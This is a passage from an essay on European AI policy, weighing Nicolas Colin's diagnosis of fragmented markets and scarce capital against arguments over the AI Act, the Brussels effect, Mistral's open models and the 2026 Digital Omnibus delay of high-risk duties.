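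He thought the GDPR failed this test. In March 2019 he told Parlons Futur that European governments had designed it to regulate American companies and that it was counter-productive, because stricter rules make it harder for small companies to enter a market. So when he rejected the over-regulation diagnosis six years later, he was not defending European rules.

Colin has not applied his standard to the AI Act, but doing so would give a mixed result. The maker of the weld-inspection software would normally face no new duties, while a supplier of AI-based medical software would face the duties for high-risk systems. The Act's information duties may even help companies that build on American models. Whether stricter duties would also make European suppliers better depends on what their customers want. According to 0100 Conferences' *Europe's AI Moment*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio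 argued in the Financial Times that industries such as aerospace and healthcare hesitate to adopt current models because they are opaque and make errors. He wants Europe to specialise in reliable AI for these industries. If he is right about what buyers want, demanding rules could raise suppliers' standards in the way Colin described in 2019.

*Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026), by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, combines an industrial strategy close to Colin's with much more confidence in regulation. It recommends that Europe concentrate on using AI in industrial production, with small models adapted to individual businesses, instead of trying to lead in the most advanced models. But Bruegel also wants the EU to enforce the AI Act more strictly, because it considers the rules a developer follows more important than the developer's nationality.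 Colin relies on exports and capital, whereas Bruegel would rely on regulated access to foreign technology, just as regulated access to electricity and telecommunications networks once allowed other industries to flourish.

### Catching up when the leading models are foreign

Both strategies assume that Europe can obtain the technology it wants to master. A manufacturer that buys a foreign machine owns it, and can take it apart and keep using it after a dispute with the supplier. A company that uses an American AI model usually rents access over the internet, so it cannot inspect the model closely, and the provider can raise the price or withdraw the model.

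Bruegel argues, reassuringly for Europe, that a lead in AI does not last. Computing becomes more efficient, and followers can train their own models on the outputs of better ones, a technique called distillation that DeepSeek reportedly used on OpenAI's models. This fits Colin's observation that rivals caught up with ChatGPT within months. But distillation requires access to the better model. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). European suppliers could not build on models kept for internal use or train their own on the outputs.

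Open models reduce the dependence because anyone can download their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run and adapt the model without the developer's permission. Many of the best open models come from China, so they may not remain available either. A Bruegel commentary published on 19 October 2026 suggested that a Chinese move to restrict foreign use of its models could show Europe that it needs to develop more of its own. Eight months earlier, the think tank had advised Europe to put adoption first.

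The French company Mistral is Europe's main developer of large models. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the company had made its largest model available to download. European manufacturers can therefore adapt the model and keep it on their own machines. This is good evidence that Europe can master a technology others pioneered, although Large 4 does not put Mistral level with the American leaders.

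Running such models also takes computing power, and according to CFG, a Brussels think tank, Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. Mistral has invested in data centres, including a €1.2 billion project in Sweden, but the shortage supports Colin's point that the gains from AI go to whoever has money and chips.

Mistral's annualised revenue had reached about $400 million by January 2026, twenty times the level of a year earlier. Part of the demand comes from customers who do not want to depend on American suppliers. *Europe's AI wake-up call* (Nolan, 2026) lists fears about sovereignty among the main themes of that summer's VivaTech fair in Paris. In May, *La Machine* (O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand) reported that Mistral's chief executive had warned of Europe becoming an "AI vassal state", a warning that also helps sell his products.

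About 60% of Mistral's revenue came from European customers. Under Studwell's export discipline, the other 40% would be the better sign that Mistral is competitive. European buyers may choose Mistral for its nationality, while customers elsewhere have less reason to buy from it unless its models are good or cheap enough.

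## The Brussels effect and the push since 2025 to simplify or delay the rules

Colin's development plan depends on foreign customers and on capital that stays in Europe. In the eighth part of the February 2025 essay, he expects Donald Trump's second presidency to threaten both. He predicts that the administration will combine protectionism with deregulation and treat any benefit to other countries as incidental. Lighter rules would hold down inflation and encourage investment in the United States, while tariffs would mean that European companies could reach American customers mainly by investing there, on American terms.

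He worries more about the political power of American technology companies. He describes a new corporate imperialism that exceeds anything from the days of the East India Company or the United Fruit Company, the American banana exporter that once dominated Central American politics. His examples are Elon Musk's interventions in German and British politics and Mark Zuckerberg's declared wish to work with Trump to impose deregulation on Europe. The European Policy Centre's *Doubling down, not backing down* cites a Politico report that Zuckerberg had urged Trump to stop the EU from fining American technology companies.

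American pressure has grown since Colin wrote. According to The Signal (2026), the EU fined Meta and Apple a combined €700 million in April 2025, Google €2.95 billion in September and X €120 million in December. None of the fines came under the AI Act. The US Trade Representative then threatened to use "every tool at its disposal" against European measures. Days later the State Department imposed visa sanctions on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the EU's law on online platforms.

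Colin does not discuss whether Europe should defend its digital rules when he advises it to promote exports and keep more of its capital instead of retaliating. Limiting capital outflows could itself provoke Washington, because Trump was pressing allies to commit hundreds of billions of dollars a year to investment in the United States, as Colin told Hidden Forces in December 2025.

Searches found no statement by Colin on the AI Act's provisions, the Brussels effect or the Digital Omnibus. The newsletter Your Daily Eko, in a summary of his 2025 paper, gives the GDPR and AI regulation as examples of "institutional constraints" that make innovation less rewarding, but the examples may be the newsletter's own. His complaint about Zuckerberg suggests he objects to American companies deciding what Europe's rules should be. He could hold that view and still dislike some of the rules, as he did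 the GDPR.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford wrote in 2023 that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts it. Both work from her theory, in which EU rules spread abroad under five conditions:

1. The EU market is too large for foreign companies to ignore.
2. The EU has the expertise and institutions to write and enforce rules.
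3. It chooses strict standards, so a company that meets them usually satisfies other countries too.
4. The rules apply to "inelastic" targets, meaning that companies cannot escape them by moving their business elsewhere.
5. The product is "non-divisible", meaning that a separate version for Europe would be impossible or too expensive.

The AI Act easily meets the condition on market size. Zach Meyers's opinion piece for the Centre for European Reform, *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025), argues that a market's influence depends on how much it imports, rather than how fast it grows. The EU takes about 30% of the world's imports of services. Meta earns 22% of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24%, although Apple's figure also includes India, the Middle East and Africa. Europe's slow growth, which worries Colin, therefore need not weaken its regulatory influence for some time.

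Regulatory capacity is more doubtful, given the shortage of expert staff that Garicano describes. Companies also need technical standards that turn the Act's broad requirements into specific ones engineers can test, but those standards are late.

The Act is strict about high-risk systems and the most advanced models, but it adds few duties for other AI. A company whose product faces no new duties in Europe has no new EU rules to apply in other markets. When Meyers wrote, few other jurisdictions had rules that competed with the strict parts of the Act. The US Congress had not passed comprehensive digital rules, and Trump had promised to scrap Biden's executive order on AI.

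The Act's targets are mostly inelastic: because it also covers foreign providers, a company can't escape the rules by moving its headquarters. Meyers adds that a manufacturer can redirect a shipment from Europe to another market, but an online service usually sells everywhere already, so it would lose its EU revenue if it left.

### Whether companies can separate the European market

AI applications meet the non-divisibility condition least well. Crum compares them to plug-ins that customers can easily replace, unlike social networks, which become more useful as more people join. Software developers and carmakers adapt AI to particular products and users, so they can also adapt it to particular countries. Many smartphone apps already differ between countries.

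Technology companies have delayed or suspended products in Europe because of rules other than the AI Act. Meta launched Threads, its rival to X, later in the EU than elsewhere because the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, limited its use of Instagram data. Apple withheld its AI features from EU users in 2024, citing the same law. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after the Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. All three products later became available to those users. The delays show that a company can withhold a product from one region, but they are weaker evidence that it would maintain a different European version for years.

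Some European versions have lasted longer. Meyers notes that Meta offered its paid alternative to targeted advertising only in Europe, and that Microsoft released a version of Windows without its media player only in the EU. He thinks companies limit a change to Europe when users dislike or ignore it. When Europeans get something better, customers elsewhere may ask why they cannot have it. Apple replaced its iPhone connector worldwide after the EU required a common charger. Separate hardware would have been expensive, and a shared charger is convenient.

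By the same reasoning, companies may apply some of the AI Act's duties outside Europe but not others. A maker of CV-screening software may give American employers the oversight tools it built for European ones, because the tools already exist and some customers will like them. But it has no reason to carry out an EU conformity assessment for a version it sells only in Texas.

General-purpose models are much harder to separate by region because training a second model for Europe would be extremely expensive. A developer that makes its model safer to satisfy the Commission will therefore probably sell the safer model everywhere. Only a few companies make the most advanced models, which helps the EU to influence them. Crum expected the AI market to remain less concentrated than the market for internet platforms, partly because DeepSeek had built a strong model efficiently, and that may still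 be true of applications.

It would be hard to prove that the EU caused such a change. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) points out that leading companies had already made commitments on testing at the 2023 AI summit in Britain, at the 2024 summit in Seoul and to the White House. If they now test their models for dangerous abilities, the Act may only have required them to do what they had already promised.

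### Whether other governments will copy the Act

The Brussels effect can also occur when other countries model their laws on the EU's. So far, fewer have done so with the AI Act than with the GDPR. CEPA, an American think tank, describes Peru as the exception, with two AI laws that resemble the EU's. It found similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil.

Crum expects regulators to borrow individual ideas from one another rather than copy the whole Act, a process that political scientists call experimentalist governance. Other countries could fairly easily copy the Act's outright bans on some practices, he argues, but most of the law sets out procedures. Providers of high-risk systems usually assess their own compliance, and standards bodies fill in the details. A government that copied the text would still have to build the institutions that decide what it requires in practice.

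Even if other countries copied the Act, that might not spread European values. Almada and Radu, as summarised by Crum, argue that the Act tries to protect fundamental rights with methods designed for product safety. A safety engineer can estimate how often a machine will injure someone, but cannot measure the harm of unequal treatment in the same way. Other countries could therefore copy the paperwork along with its weaknesses.

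Meyers is more confident that EU rules will remain influential. As part of his case, he reports that 81% of the standards from CENELEC, a European standards body, are identical to global ones, and he takes this as a sign of European influence. Crum sees the same international connections as a reason to doubt that Europe can set standards alone. The percentage doesn't show how much influence Europe has, because the identical standards may have started in Europe or elsewhere.

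Even Meyers thinks the Brussels effect could fade because some EU laws make unrealistic demands on foreign governments, annoy consumers or overlap in confusing ways. He also criticises member states for adding their own requirements to EU digital laws, which forces companies to change their practices from country to country. Companies then have no single European rule to adopt worldwide.

### From Draghi's proposed pause to the Digital Omnibus

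By 2025, the Act's critics included large European companies. Shortly before the duties for general-purpose models took effect that August, Lufthansa and others signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause on those duties and on the rules for high-risk systems, Sifted reported. The signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and argued that such rules threatened both European AI companies and the industries that wanted to use AI.

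Draghi made a narrower request in September 2025, calling for a suspension of the high-risk rules, as Silicon Continent reports. In the speech, reproduced in the Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he said AI also depended on cloud storage, supercomputing, cybersecurity and advanced networks. He welcomed plans for at least five AI "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced chips, and urged Europeans to act together.

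The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. One of its two proposals would amend the GDPR and consolidate rules on data, and the other would simplify the AI Act (Mayer Brown, *EU Omnibus*, 2026). According to the law firm bpv Grigorescu, the AI proposal would reduce registration duties for systems that operate in a sensitive area but perform only narrow or procedural tasks. It would also create an EU-wide "sandbox" from 2028, where companies could test AI under the AI Office's supervision.

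Legislators adopted the changes to the AI Act in 2026, mainly delaying the high-risk duties.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
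| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |

Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Ratchet* (2026) interprets the amendment as an early rollback that reverses the Brussels effect. That overstates the change, since legislators also added a ban and left the rules for general-purpose models in force. The delay does make the high-risk rules less useful as an example for others. Foreign governments cannot yet study how they work in practice, and foreign companies have less reason to adopt them early.

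The Commission's powers over general-purpose models grew while the high-risk rules were delayed. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce serious risks and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine providers, although Crum expects fines only after a long exchange in which the company can respond and correct the problem. American companies lead this part of the market, so the EU has kept the rules most likely to cause another dispute with Washington.

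### The arguments over simplification

Supporters of simplification say companies cannot comply efficiently with laws that repeat or contradict one another. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists inconsistent definitions, separate reporting channels and fragmented enforcement among the problems. In May 2026, more than 20 technology industry associations warned member states against weakening the wider Omnibus, according to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2026). The associations particularly wanted to keep the changes to GDPR definitions and a single EU channel for reporting cyber incidents.

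The best argument for delaying the high-risk rules is that the standards are late. A small company that must comply before it knows which tests will satisfy the authorities may pay for the work twice. This justifies waiting until the standards are ready, but it doesn't justify abandoning the requirements.

Garicano wants a broader change. In August 2026, when the first high-risk duties would have begun had they not been postponed, he still said in Il Foglio's *The bicycle belongs to Draghi* (2026) that Europe was cycling towards "a wall of bureaucracy". He called for a return to the founding aims of growth, prosperity and a single market.

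Opponents fear that Europe will lose protection and political influence without gaining an industry. In *Europe's Tech Firms Need Regulation to Grow*, Max von Thun argues that weakening the AI Act and the GDPR threatens European sovereignty. He wants tough enforcement against large technology companies and major investment in European technology. The Fortune article compares dropping AI tests to abolishing safety checks on Chinese toys in the hope of exporting more European toys. The comparison fits the most advanced models, which few European companies make, better than it fits high-risk systems, where European suppliers have to pay for the checks themselves.

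### What Colin's diagnosis implies for the delay

Colin has not commented on the Omnibus, so what follows is inferred from his diagnosis. If fragmented markets and scarce capital are the main causes of Europe's weakness, postponing the high-risk rules should not fix it. A maker of CV-screening software would save money on compliance until December 2027, but it would still face the other costs of expanding.

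His diagnosis also gives a reason to value some parts of the Omnibus more than others. A single reporting channel or an EU-wide sandbox would reduce differences between countries, which he accepts as a minor source of fragmentation. A delay leaves those differences in place, and they may persist after it ends if national authorities use the extra time to develop separate interpretations.

Other writers reach similar conclusions without relying on Colin. In *Europe is chasing the wrong fix for its growth crisis*, Tordoir, Guttenberg and Redeker (2026) say that European governments misdiagnose the problem when they expect cutting red tape to restore growth. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) names underfunding, divided markets and reliance on foreign infrastructure as the real obstacles to Europe's digital revival. The first two obstacles closely match Colin's explanation.

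The delay will not show clearly who is right. If European AI companies fail to grow faster before December 2027, Garicano can reply that investors were already preparing for the rules to return, or that the GDPR still held companies back. If they do grow faster, the cause could be better models or new public investment. It would be more useful to compare European companies that sell high-risk systems with similar companies that do not, before and after the duties begin. If regulation is only a minor obstacle, the two groups should develop similarly.
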